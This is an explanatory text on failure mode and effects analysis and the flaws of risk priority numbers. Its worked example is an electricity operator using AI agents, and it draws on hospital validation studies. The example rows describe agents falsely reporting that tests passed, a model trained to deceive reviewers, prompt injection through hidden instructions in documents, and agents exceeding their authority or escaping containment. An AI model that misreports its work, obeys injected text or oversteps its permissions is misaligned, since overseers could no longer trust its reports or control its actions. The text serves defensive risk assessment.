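As with the brake pipe, the team traces each effect upwards. In row A, a control program gets a wrong setting, then a substation disconnects, and then a district loses power. The team rates severity by the final effect.

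That rating depends on whether the other safeguards are working. Lindsey assumes that a working backup is available, because analysts would otherwise overestimate the risk, and suggests noting how much worse the effect would be without it. The severity of 6 in row B is based on the assumption that staff can take over by hand. If they couldn't, an untested change might cut off a district, as in row A. The severity would then be at least 7 and the RPN at least 210. A reader who sees only the 6 can't tell whether the team assumed that staff could take over.

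The team can also trace a cause to different depths. In row B, the operator sees an unreliable test server and a rule that lets an agent close a task by filing a report. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the cause goes back to the model's training, where developers reward outputs that trick human reviewers and end up with a deceptive model. The table should include both kinds of cause, because the operator can repair the server and change the rule, but only the supplier can change the training.

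Barsalou notes that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part of the causal chain the analyst is looking at. False test reports are the failure mode in row B, but they also contribute to the failure in row A, since a reviewer is more likely to approve a faulty change that appears to have passed its tests. The team should link the two rows so that nobody treats them as unrelated risks.

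Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, offer a useful checklist for row D. They trace unsafe actions by AI agents to ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions, mistaken targets and the lack of any way to undo an action. These causes need different remedies. For example, clearer instructions would not help much if an agent with a password for every substation picked the wrong substation.

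### Recording controls and rating the rows

In the car industry's version, controls that make a failure less likely affect the occurrence rating, and controls that catch it affect the detection rating. In row D, the permission checks therefore affect the occurrence rating, and the monitor affects the detection rating.

Lindsey's scales run from 1 to 5 and combine detection with prevention in one rating, which makes it easier to count the same control twice. In Lindsey's example, an analyst rates a failure as having some chance of happening and doing major damage, but also as certain to be caught and either prevented or limited, so at least one of the ratings must be wrong.

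Incident records are the most natural evidence for row A. Suppose the operator installed 2,000 changes last year, and 10 of them were faulty but had passed review, a rate of 0.5%. If the team defined an occurrence rating of 5 as 0.1% to 1% of changes, row A gets a 5. The true rate may be higher, because the records include only faults that somebody noticed.

An occurrence rating depends on the total of 2,000 as much as on the 10. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by the number of these events gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Many reports of AI incidents don't include a measure of use, such as miles driven, so they can suggest failure modes but can't support an occurrence rating.

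To set the detection rating in row A, the operator can plant 50 faults in changes and see how many the tests and reviewers catch. If they catch 41, or 82%, a rating of 4 might be reasonable. The reviewers should not know which changes contain planted faults, because they would probably read those more carefully.

Row B needs an evaluation, because ordinary records won't reveal a false report that everyone believed. The team could switch off the test server during 300 trial tasks and count how often an agent still claims that the tests passed. Pan and colleagues recommend such accelerated tests, which use faults, misleading inputs or heavy use to bring out failures sooner. If the agents make 30 false claims, the rate is 10% when the server is down. If the server is down for one real task in five, and the agents report honestly at other times, the overall rate is 2%. The team would score this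 as a 6 if it has defined 6 as between 1% and 5%.

For row C, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) could hide hostile instructions in 200 documents. Suppose the agents follow 12 of them, and the alerts stop only 5 of those 12 before any harm. That result supports a poor detection rating. The test also shows that the agents follow about 6% of the hostile instructions they encounter, but the analysis team needs security reports or expert judgment to estimate how often real attackers will try. Skilled attackers will also change their methods when one stops working.

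Row D is the hardest to rate. Pan and colleagues cite cyber-security evaluations in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems. These incidents show that the failure is possible, but they happened with ordinary safeguards reduced or disabled, so the operator can't assume the same frequency for its own system.

Trial runs don't do much to rule out rare failures either. If the agents exceeded their authority in 0.3% of runs, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 simulated runs (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, all under realistic conditions.

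The 2 in row D therefore rests mostly on expert judgment, so the earlier problems of choosing experts and wording questions also affect this one cell of the table. The question is at least narrower than one about human extinction. Experts can discuss particular permissions and a particular monitor, and a simulation can show when they are wrong about either.

Lindsey recommends writing the source next to each occurrence rating, such as a report number or the name and position of the person who estimated it. Readers of this table would then see that the 5 in row A comes from 2,000 changes and the 2 in row D from a meeting. Pan and colleagues add that the affected parts need retesting whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, which may happen every few weeks for AI agents.

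### Acting and rating again

A team that ranked the rows by RPN would start with row B and leave row D, the regional blackout, tied for last. This is one of the RPN's faults as a ranking. The car industry's newer priority table, as Barsalou reproduces it, puts only row D in the highest class. A sensible team would work on row D at once, whatever its RPN.

Barsalou writes that each action needs a person responsible for it and a due date. VDA QMC also requires confirmation that the action worked. The next table gives the operator's plan, without the dates. The team hopes to achieve the new ratings, which should replace the old ones only after the controls pass their tests.

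| Row | Action | Owner | Test of the control | Hoped-for ratings (severity, occurrence, detection) | New RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Run each change on a simulated control room for a week | Head of control software | Plant 50 new faults and count those caught | 7, 5, 3 | 105 |
| B | Have the test server send results directly to reviewers | Test manager | Switch off the server and check that no change can proceed | 6, 6, 2 | 72 |
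| C | Remove installation rights from agents that read outside text | Head of security | Repeat the red-team attack with new documents | 9, 2, 6 | 108 |
| D | Add hardware that stops software from disconnecting more than one district | Director of grid operations | Order agents in a simulator to disconnect two districts | 7, 2, 7 | 98 |

In row B, the occurrence rating stays at 6 because the agents may make false claims as often as before, but reviewers no longer depend on those claims. Row D is unusual because its severity falls. Better prevention or detection doesn't make an accident less harmful when it happens, so Barsalou says that lowering severity takes a new concept. In one example, a university was worried about the cost of renovating new student housing, so it switched to interior rooms with layouts that it could easily change, and the severity fell from 7 to 3. The operator's hardware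 also lowers severity, because even agents that ignored all their instructions could black out only one district. But the hardware must be out of the agents' reach. Pan and colleagues likewise want an independent check on agents' actions that the agents can't disable or alter.

NASA warns that fixes often introduce new errors. After a storm, control-room staff may need to disconnect several districts quickly to save the rest of the grid, and the new hardware would stop them. This new failure mode needs its own row. The operator might give staff a physical key that overrides the limit, but the analysis would then have to cover what happens if the key is lost or if staff leave it permanently switched on.

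The table also needs updating after an incident or a change to the system. A team starting a new project can begin with an old table, but Barsalou advises against copying its ratings unchanged. An occurrence rating for last year's agents may be wrong for a new model that writes better code but has wider permissions.

### Comparison with a single probability

If a consultant had instead told the operator that its agents had a 3% chance of causing a regional blackout within ten years, the board could have compared that figure with the expected savings or asked an insurer for a quote. But the test manager would have learned nothing about the unreliable server or the false reports. Row B gives the manager a cause to fix, a control to install and a test that could show within a day that the control doesn't work. Someone who thinks the analysis is too optimistic can also challenge a particular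 rating and propose an experiment to settle it.

However, the table can't give the board its 3%. The RPNs of the four original rows add up to 622, but that total has no meaning, because splitting row A into separate rows for day and night would raise it without making the grid more dangerous.

The table also handles combinations of failures poorly. Barsalou lists failures that require several events at once as a weakness of the method. Hostile text might redirect one agent, as in row C, but if every copy reads the same document, it could also trigger row D. The team could add rows for pairs of failures, and one sample rule in NASA's guide treats double failures as credible where the result could be catastrophic. But a table with 300 failure modes has 44,850 possible pairs, so the team would have to choose which to examine.

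Adding agents as checkers may help less than it seems to. If two agents each miss one fault in 100 and their mistakes are independent, only one fault in 10,000 will get past both. Two copies of the same model might miss the same faults, in which case one in 100 would still get past both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates.

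Failures that nobody thought of are a harder problem. NASA warns that a software FMEA may miss some failure modes and that its results depend on the analyst's knowledge. The operator's four rows omit model drift, a risk that the cyber-security agencies name. They also omit the possibility that staff forget how to run the grid by hand after years of leaving its software to the agents, which would undermine the severity rating in row B.

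The operator can roughly estimate how many failure modes are missing by having two teams make their lists separately. Suppose one team finds 60 failure modes and the other finds 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all failure modes, there are 50 ÷ ⅔ = 75 in total. The teams found 70 between them, so about five are missing. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number missing is probably higher, because a failure that is hard for one team to imagine is likely to be hard for the other too.

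## Ranking failure modes and where the risk priority number misleads

The electricity operator's failure mode B has the highest risk priority number (RPN) at 180, followed by C at 162. The regional blackout in row D ties for last with the district outage in row A, at 140 each.

The ratings for severity, occurrence and detection, in that order, are (7, 5, 4) for A, (6, 6, 5) for B, (9, 3, 6) for C and (10, 2, 7) for D. In all four rows, severity and occurrence add up to 12. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so multiplication favours B (6 × 6 = 36) over D (10 × 2 = 20). D ties with A, at 140, only because of its poor detection rating. Multiplication can give middling ratings too much weight, particularly when a failure is severe but rare. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) list this among the known faults of the RPN in *PTCOG Treatment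 Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, a white paper on proton therapy for cancer.

Small changes in the ratings can also overturn the ranking. If the team raised D's occurrence rating from 2 to 3, its RPN would rise from 140 to 210, moving the row from last place to first. Raising D's detection rating from 7 to 8 would add only 20. The team chose the occurrence rating in a meeting, so the rank of the most dangerous row depends on the least certain number in the table. Other teams whose ratings were all within one point of this team's could score row D anywhere from 54 (9 × 1 × 6) to 240 (10 × 3 × 8).

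### Multiplying ranks

The ratings are on ordinal scales, which give an order but not the distance between steps. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply "high risk" by "low severity", but that the same operation seems reasonable once numbers replace the words.

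Since only the order of the severity scores matters, the team could replace 9 with 12 and 10 with 20 without losing any information. Row C would then score 12 × 3 × 6 = 216 and row D would score 20 × 2 × 7 = 280, while A and B would stay at 140 and 180. The ranking would change from B, C, then A and D tied, to D, C, B, A. The team has learned nothing new about the grid, so at least one of the rankings must result from the choice of labels, and the team can't tell which from the scale.

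The reliability engineer Bowles made this objection in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), and also criticized the scale for having gaps and for giving very different failures the same score. RPNs range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of the whole numbers in that range can occur, because each RPN is the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10. So an RPN can't have a prime factor above 7, which rules out 11, 13, 22 and many others. The gaps are widest near the top, where the next value below 1,000 is 900.

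*A new risk prioritization model for reliability assessment in design phase* (De Sá, 2017) lists all 120 possible values and how many combinations of ratings produce each. The median is 105, and only 6% of combinations score above 500. Row D's 140 is higher than the scores of 578 of the 1,000 possible combinations, though it looks low on a scale that runs to 1,000. Twelve combinations produce exactly 140. One is (2, 7, 10), a frequent failure that nobody can detect and that hardly matters. A severity of 2 means that the customer isn't annoyed, according to the scale reproduced in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001).

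### Cut-offs

Some companies require action on every failure mode above a fixed RPN. Barsalou advises against such cut-offs, but notes that some customers insist on them. The studies de Sá reviewed used cut-offs as far apart as 100 and 300. With a cut-off of 150, the operator would act on rows B and C but not on the regional blackout.

A cut-off also gives the team a reason to adjust the ratings instead of the system. If the team lowers B's detection rating from 5 to 4 and C's from 6 to 5, these rows fall to 144 and 135. No row is then above 150, so the operator has no work to do. Neither change would seem outrageous. According to de Sá, Bowles warned in 1998 that cut-offs can lead to unproductive "number games" that make the ratings less reliable.

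### Equal scores and unequal losses

Some published scales attach a rate to each rating, so readers can check what an RPN implies. De Sá reproduces these standard values.

| Rating | Occurrence: failure rate | Detection: chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0–5% |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 6–15% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 16–25% |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 26–35% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 36–45% |
| 6 | 1 in 200 | 46–55% |
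| 7 | 1 in 100 | 56–65% |
| 8 | 1 in 20 | 66–75% |
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 76–85% |
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 86–100% |

From 2 to 10, the occurrence rating grows fivefold, while the failure rate it represents grows 10,000-fold. But each step up the detection scale raises the chance of missing a failure by about 10 percentage points. The RPN treats a step on either scale the same way.

The operator's agents could cut off a district in two more ways, both with a severity of 7. The first is rare, but tests would miss it about 93% of the time, so its ratings are (7, 2, 10). The second affects half of all changes, but tests catch about 90% of these faults, so its ratings are (7, 10, 2). Both have an RPN of 140. The first fault gets through in about one change in 21,500 (1/20,000 × 93%), and the second in one change in 20 (1/2 × 10%). If a district blackout costs $1 million, the expected loss per change is about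 $47 for the first and $50,000 for the second. The second loss is about a thousand times larger, whatever a blackout costs, since the cost is the same for both faults.

The choice of scale can also change the ranking. In the operator's records, 0.5% of changes, or one in 200, were faulty and passed review. That rate is a 5 on the operator's scale but a 6 on the published scale. A 6 would raise row A to 168 and put it ahead of the attack in row C if the other ratings stayed the same. An RPN is therefore hard to interpret without its rating tables, and comparing RPNs from companies that use different tables is pointless.

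### The ceiling on severity

The highest severity rating on Franceschini and Galetto's scale is for a "Hazardous effect" that is safety-related and sudden. The scale doesn't mention the number of people harmed, so one death and the death of everyone get the same top rating, as they do under the military's 1980 categories. Suppose one of the operator's agents could switch on a power line while a technician is repairing it. If the team gave the technician's death an occurrence rating of 3 and human extinction a 2, with a detection rating of 7 for both, the technician's death would rank higher, with a risk priority number of 210 compared with 140 for extinction.

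A longer severity scale would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose 10 stands for one death and each further point for ten times as many. The death of all eight billion people would then rate about 20. But with the other ratings unchanged, raising severity from 10 to 20 only doubles the RPN, from 140 to 280. One death would also score 280 if its occurrence rating were 4.

### Other rankings based on the ratings

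Adding the ratings is one way to make a longer scale work. If each point on every scale stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as many deaths or ten times the failure rate, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the real quantities. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) reports that the current international FMEA standard includes this sum as an alternative for such logarithmic scales. The four rows then score 16, 17, 18 and 19, with D at the top. The published tables above don't meet the condition, though, because the occurrence rate grows by a factor of two or five at each step and the detection scale isn't logarithmic. The operator would have to write new scales before it could trust the sum. Adding also produces more ties, with up to 75 combinations sharing one score.

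In the comments below his article *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011), the statistician Donald Wheeler calls all RPNs "nonsense" and recommends ranking failures without arithmetic, using a code that lists severity, occurrence and detection in that order. The team sorts by severity first and uses the other ratings only to break ties. This is consistent with the ordinal scales and puts D first, but it can be too rigid. One reader asked whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. In an AI assessment, any extinction scenario, however far-fetched, would outrank every less severe failure.

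Respecting the scales doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking either. Franceschini and Galetto propose a method that, when all three ratings are equally important, scores each failure by its lowest rating, so a failure has to be severe, frequent and hard to detect to rank high. The regional blackout comes last because its occurrence rating is 2. A team can give severity more importance under this method, but has to decide how much more.

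The 2019 handbook by the car industry groups AIAG and VDA replaces the RPN with an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low, which the team looks up in a table that weighs severity most, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou explains that the team must either act on a High rating or justify in writing why it did not. It should do one of the two for a Medium rating, and needs to do neither for a Low one. Row D is rated High and the other three rows Medium.

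| Method | A | B | C | D | D with an occurrence rating of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 140 | 180 | 162 | 140 | 70 |
| Sum of ratings | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Lowest rating | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Severity first | 3rd | 4th | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Action Priority | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

Barsalou tested Action Priority on 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Of the 3,199 with a High priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a team with a cut-off of 100 would have ignored them. Another 625 combinations had a Low priority but an RPN of 100 or more. A frequent, undetectable nuisance (3, 7, 10) has an RPN of 210, higher than any of the operator's four rows, but its priority is Low. Action Priority is clearly better than the RPN at keeping trivial problems from outranking dangerous ones. It still doesn't determine whether to start with A, B or C, and a severity of 10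 covers everything from one death to extinction.

The last column of the table is the most worrying for AI. On the occurrence scale in Franceschini and Galetto, a 1 means "Failure unlikely. History shows no failure." A team could give that rating to almost any catastrophe that has never happened. With an occurrence rating of 1, the RPN can't exceed 100, and the Action Priority is Low whatever the other ratings are. Lowering row D's occurrence rating by one point therefore moves its Action Priority straight from High to Low, and the handbook no longer requires the operator to act. A team that has never seen its agents exceed their authority could easily make that change in good faith.

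### The criticality number

The US military's 1980 standard avoids occurrence ratings if failure rates are available. It calculates a criticality number for each failure mode:

Cₘ = β × α × λₚ × t

PTC's *Failure Mode Criticality*, a help page from a software company, defines the terms. λₚ is the part's failure rate, and t is the time or number of operating cycles. The failure mode ratio, α, is the share of the part's failures that take this form. The effect probability, β, is the chance that such a failure leads to the effect in question. For rare failures, the result is roughly the number of harmful events to expect during t, so 0.4 means twice as many expected events as 0.2.

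Suppose the operator's agents fail in some way in 5% of their 2,000 changes a year, which makes 100 failures (λₚ × t). Row A had 10 faulty changes a year in the records, so its α is 0.1. Row B's rate of 2% gives 40 false reports a year and an α of 0.4. The values for rows C and D, all the effect probabilities and all the costs are invented.

| Row | α | β | Cₘ (events a year) | Cost of one event | Expected loss a year |
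|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | $2 million | $400,000 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | $100 million | $2 million |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.005 | $2 billion | $10 million |

Row D has the lowest criticality number because the formula doesn't include severity. Analysts following the standard put each failure in one of four severity categories and compare the numbers within a category. Rows C and D could both cause deaths, so both belong in the top category, where C ranks above D even though D would do far more damage. The standard fixes the RPN's arithmetic but still caps severity. The Department of Defense also asks for a separate list of the failure modes in the top two categories, so an unlikely catastrophe stays on that list, whereas a cut-off could exclude it.

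The last two columns go beyond the standard and multiply each criticality number by a cost. This puts D first and B, which had the highest RPN, last. *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) proposes a similar switch to expected cost, partly because managers understand money better than ratings. However, Flaig's formula also divides by 11 minus the detection rating, which reintroduces the ordinal scale. Improving detection from 10 to 5 would cut the calculated risk to a sixth, but in the published table above, the same improvement cuts the share of missed failures only from about 93% to 40%. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence also applies to expected cost.

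The bigger weakness is that someone has to supply the numbers. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* notes that the calculation requires failure-rate data. ReliaWiki's *Criticality Analysis* adds that the formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for agents whose model may change every few weeks. The operator can count false test reports, but it has no record of dozens of agents exceeding their authority together. If the true frequency is a hundredth of the guess in row D, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the row drops from first place to last. For an event nobody has seen, the criticality number can be just as arbitrary as a rating, even though it doesn't round an unlikely catastrophe down to a 1, so an honest team would show a range of values.

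### Risk matrices

Analysts who lack failure rates can use the standard's other method, a risk matrix, which places each failure in a grid of severity against likelihood. Many organisations use risk matrices without any failure mode analysis. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks often land in the same cell. Cox also found that matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

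Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. An American military safety standard classes both as frequent. It rates the one-ounce spill as negligible in severity, and therefore a medium risk, and the 10-pound spill as marginal or critical, and therefore a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

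Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when more severe hazards are less frequent. A two-by-two matrix might be divided at a probability of 50% and a loss of $50 million, with hazards below both thresholds rated low, those above both rated high, and the rest rated medium. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is then a low risk, with an expected loss of $14 million. A 60% chance of losing $15 million is a medium risk, although its expected loss is only $9 million. If all of a company's hazards lie on the straight line between these two, a manager who always deals with medium risks before low ones will always choose the smaller expected loss, while a coin flip would choose the larger one half the time.

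Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that many situations have this pattern, with a mix of frequent, mild risks and rare, severe ones. In the operator's table, for example, each increase in severity comes with an equal decrease in occurrence. The pattern is also likely in an AI assessment that ranges from wrong answers, which happen daily, to catastrophes that have never happened.

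Cox also set conditions that a reasonable matrix should meet. One, as Krisper explains it, is that a small change in the inputs shouldn't move a risk directly from the lowest class to the highest. The Action Priority table fails this condition, since raising the occurrence rating by one point can move row D from Low to High.

Even a well-designed matrix may be hard to read. The Winton Centre in Cambridge, which studies how people understand risk, tested a version whose cells grow larger as the risk increases. *The Risk Matrix* reports that people who used this version to decide which of several risks was worse answered 11 of 18 questions correctly, which the centre counts as an improvement.

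Krisper concludes that organisations should give up matrices and ordinal scales and instead estimate real quantities, with ranges to show the uncertainty. This is right for fuel leaks, because people can measure the fuel, and it is also right for rows A and B. For row D, the range might run from once in a decade to once in 100,000 years, which shows the uncertainty better than a rating of 2 but doesn't produce a ranking either. Krisper acknowledges that quantitative methods can also leave out important factors, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was good.

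### The case for keeping the RPN

The RPN is still used despite these criticisms, partly because it is simple. Ciani and colleagues compared several replacement formulas and found that each solved some problems and introduced others, so they consider the classical RPN still suitable in many cases. Their conclusion seems too generous to the RPN for catastrophic failures, because adding the ratings or sorting by severity is no harder than multiplying, and both put the regional blackout first.

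Emert and colleagues offer a more careful defence of the RPN. They concede that multiplying ordinal ratings isn't strictly valid, and use it only to compare safety measures within one process, with the same scales before and after. In their study, experts rated 44 ways proton therapy can go wrong, first with no patient-specific checks and then with each of three kinds of check. Checking the treatment machine's log files reduced the total score by 40.3%, direct measurement by 34.7% and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues warn readers not to treat these percentages as reductions in real risk, and they draw conclusions from broad patterns instead of individual rows of the table.

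The operator's plan from the previous section shows the limits of this defence. The four actions reduce the total RPN from 622 to 383, or by 38%. With the relabelled severity scale, on which 9 becomes 12 and 10 becomes 20, they reduce it by 49%. Every row improves with both sets of labels, so the RPN does show that the plan helps, but it can't show which action helps most. With the usual labels, sending test results directly to reviewers reduces the total by 108 points, while the hardware that prevents a regional blackout reduces it by only 42. With the other labels, the hardware reduces it by 182. The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% in the proton study could be just as sensitive to the labels, though the third method is so far behind that its position is probably safer.

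Practitioners often reply that the number was only meant to start a discussion. William Levinson, commenting on Wheeler's article, calls the RPN an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it. Another reader argues that quality engineers spend too much energy on scoring and too little on describing failures, causes and controls. These are good reasons to do failure mode analysis, and even Wheeler, who never uses the method, concedes that before production starts it is better than doing nothing. They are weaker reasons to multiply the ratings, because a team could have the same discussion with the three ratings side by side and would be less tempted to stop at the top of a sorted list.

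Careful teams don't rely on the RPN for dangerous failures. Franceschini and Galetto describe a policy of reviewing every failure with a severity above 9 or an RPN above 500. Of the operator's rows, only the regional blackout would qualify. Tom Hopper, a product developer who also commented on Wheeler's article, has teams put failures rated 9 or 10 in a separate class and deal with those first, using the RPN only to rank failures within each class. The operator would then deal with rows C and D before B and A.

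Separate review fixes the RPN's worst fault as long as the top severity class is small, as it usually is for a car or a control room. An assessment of advanced AI could have dozens of rows with a severity of 10, covering outcomes from a single death to human extinction. Ranking those rows by RPN would bring back the original problem, since row C, at 162, would still rank above row D, at 140. The team would have to write down how many people each failure could kill and take that into account when ranking the rows.

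## How well failure tables have matched real failures

A failure mode table can fail in three ways. The team may leave a failure out, the team may give it a misleading rating, or the organisation may do nothing about a failure that was listed and rated correctly. The best evidence on listing and rating comes from hospitals, because researchers there can compare a table with records of what went wrong. Spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power offer fewer but far more serious cases, and NASA and the nuclear regulators also calculated probabilities.

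### Two teams, two lists

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested the method by having two teams analyse the same process in two hospitals of one English health trust. The process was prescribing, giving and monitoring vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012) reports that both teams divided the process into the same five steps and listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. The teams' ratings also differed markedly, so they would have spent the trust's money on different problems.

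Each team found only about a third of what the other found. The earlier calculation for the electricity operator's two teams, applied here, gives an estimated total of about 147 failure modes (50 ÷ 0.34). Together, the hospital teams found 83. Some of the disagreement between the teams may reflect real differences between the two hospitals.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ruled out that explanation in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* by studying a single service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. They matched two groups of five people by profession and gave them the same diagram of the service and the same facilitators on the same day. One group spent six hours on the hospital version of FMEA and found 72 hazards. The other spent two hours on a structured brainstorming method called SWIFT and found 61. Each group found less than half of the other's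 hazards, even counting partial matches.

The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to pursue. None of the 12 had a full match on the other list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. Potts and colleagues estimate that the service had about 190 hazards, of which the two groups found about 110. Because the groups differed in both method and members, the study can't show how much each contributed to the difference between the lists.

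Earlier investigations of incidents at the same service had pointed to poor communication with family doctors and other services. Neither group said much about this, because the diagram covered only the service's own work. The electricity operator could miss similar problems, because its boundary leaves out the grid and the company that trains the model. The operator does list the links across the boundary, but this helps only if the team then asks how each link could fail.

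### Comparing the list with incident reports

Two teams can also agree on a list and both be wrong, so researchers have compared failure tables with incidents that staff reported. Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents from a three-year period. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) compares the two for stereotactic body radiotherapy, which aims high doses at a small target. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) covers radiotherapy for lung cancer at a British hospital.

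| Study | Reported incidents | Not in the failure table | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 13 | 34% |

The shares are surprisingly similar for different processes and teams. Yang and colleagues report a much lower 17%, but they divide the 13 missed failures by all 76 that either source had found, including 43 that nobody had ever reported. Their figure measures how much the incident reports added to the list. Dividing by only the 33 reported failures gives 39%, which is the share of real failures that the table missed.

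Seven of the nine incidents missing from the antibiotic tables were doses that nobody gave, the most commonly reported problem. One extra row would have covered all seven. The standard prompts for finding failure modes begin with the complete loss of a function, so a team that asked "what if nobody does this?" at every step should have caught these omissions. The experts probably concentrated on ways to give the drugs wrongly because that is what they know best.

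Of the 13 incidents that the lung radiotherapy team missed, nine were delays or problems with appointment times. The team may have seen these as administrative matters outside the scope of a radiation risk assessment. The other four were two missed scans, a failure to tell a patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. The test wasn't blind, because Gilmore had used the hospital's earlier risk assessments to help draft the table.

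Yang and colleagues report that the 13 missed failures ranked in the lower half by RPN and were less severe on average. But an earlier conference abstract on the same work, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), put them in the middle half and noted that the hospital's own incident system had classed three of them as severe or critical. The team's later scores may be better informed, but people have some incentive to rate a failure as minor after learning that they overlooked it.

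Teams can fill gaps in the list by reading incident reports before or after making it. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to their table this way. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot in which a safety officer checked staff reports of new problems against the existing list of failure modes. This method works for false test reports and faulty code, which the electricity operator's agents produce every month, but it does little for a regional blackout, because no incident report exists until the first blackout has happened. For such failures a team has to rely on imagination, and the hospital studies suggest that one team thinks of perhaps a third to two-thirds of the failure modes there are to find.

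### Comparing the ratings

The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, while staff who had reported matching incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Shebl and colleagues see this discrepancy as a reason to doubt the teams' ratings, but underreporting may explain it. They cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic review of patient records. At that rate, one report a year would represent about 17 events a year, or more than one a month, which roughly matches the teams' estimates.

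The severity ratings differed too. Incident reports described no harm or minor harm, while the teams mostly gave ratings between 5 and 7 out of 10. The staff who reported incidents knew what had happened to the patient, whereas the teams had to imagine it and probably thought of bad cases. Both could be right about a failure that usually does no harm but occasionally damages a patient's kidneys, and a single severity rating can't express that range.

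Team members also disagree more than a finished table shows. When Gilmore and Rowbottom's seven team members first scored 34 failure modes separately, their ratings differed by more than five points on half of them. The team then met and agreed on one figure for each. The order of the table also depended on the ranking method. Coaching patients' breathing unnecessarily had the highest RPN, with a severity of 5. Treating the wrong patient, which had a severity of 10, wasn't in the top ten by RPN but came near the top when the hospital sorted by severity first.

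*Implementation of an FMEA-guided quality-improvement workflow is associated with improved setup accuracy* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how well eight raters at a Chinese cancer hospital agreed. The reliability coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when scores are unrelated, was 0.76 for the risk priority number (RPN) before the hospital made its improvements and 0.51 afterwards. Those figures are for the average of all eight raters' scores, and the usual conversion (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives only 0.28 and 0.12 for a single rater. The coefficients would probably be higher for a full table, because all 11 failure modes had been chosen for being risky and raters find it harder to agree on the order of similar items, but an RPN assigned by one person still deserves little trust.

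### Effects on safety

A flawed list could still make patients safer if it leads staff to fix real problems. Wen and colleagues compared 63 lung cancer patients treated before their hospital acted on its FMEA with 65 treated afterwards. The median RPN of the 11 failure modes fell from 177.5 to 39, but the same eight people gave both sets of scores and knew what the hospital had changed. Scan measurements, which are harder to influence, showed that staff positioned patients more accurately in every direction. The number of patients with adverse events fell from seven to two, but with so few events, the true effect could be anything from a 94% reduction to a 28% increase. The staff also had more practice by the second period, which may account for some of the improvement.

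Galasso, Ruta and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Failure Mode and Effects Analysis and Other Prospective Risk Analysis Approaches*, reviewed 14 studies of moving patients within hospitals, most of them seriously ill. Four of the studies reported fewer adverse events after the hospital acted on its analysis, but Galasso and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish cause and effect.

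*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covered 62 hazard analyses and found that most of the recommended fixes added checks, procedures or training, which increased the department's workload. Very few analysts redesigned a process to remove the source of a failure. Adding checks can eventually leave staff tired and hurried, which is itself a cause of failures.

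The analysis also takes time. Published hospital FMEAs have typically involved eight people in eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of work. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes smaller teams at a Finnish children's hospital that mostly met twice. They completed eight analyses, identifying 59 failure modes and planning 52 actions. Staff had proposed 19 topics, but seven were dropped because nobody had time, so those topics never got a failure table.

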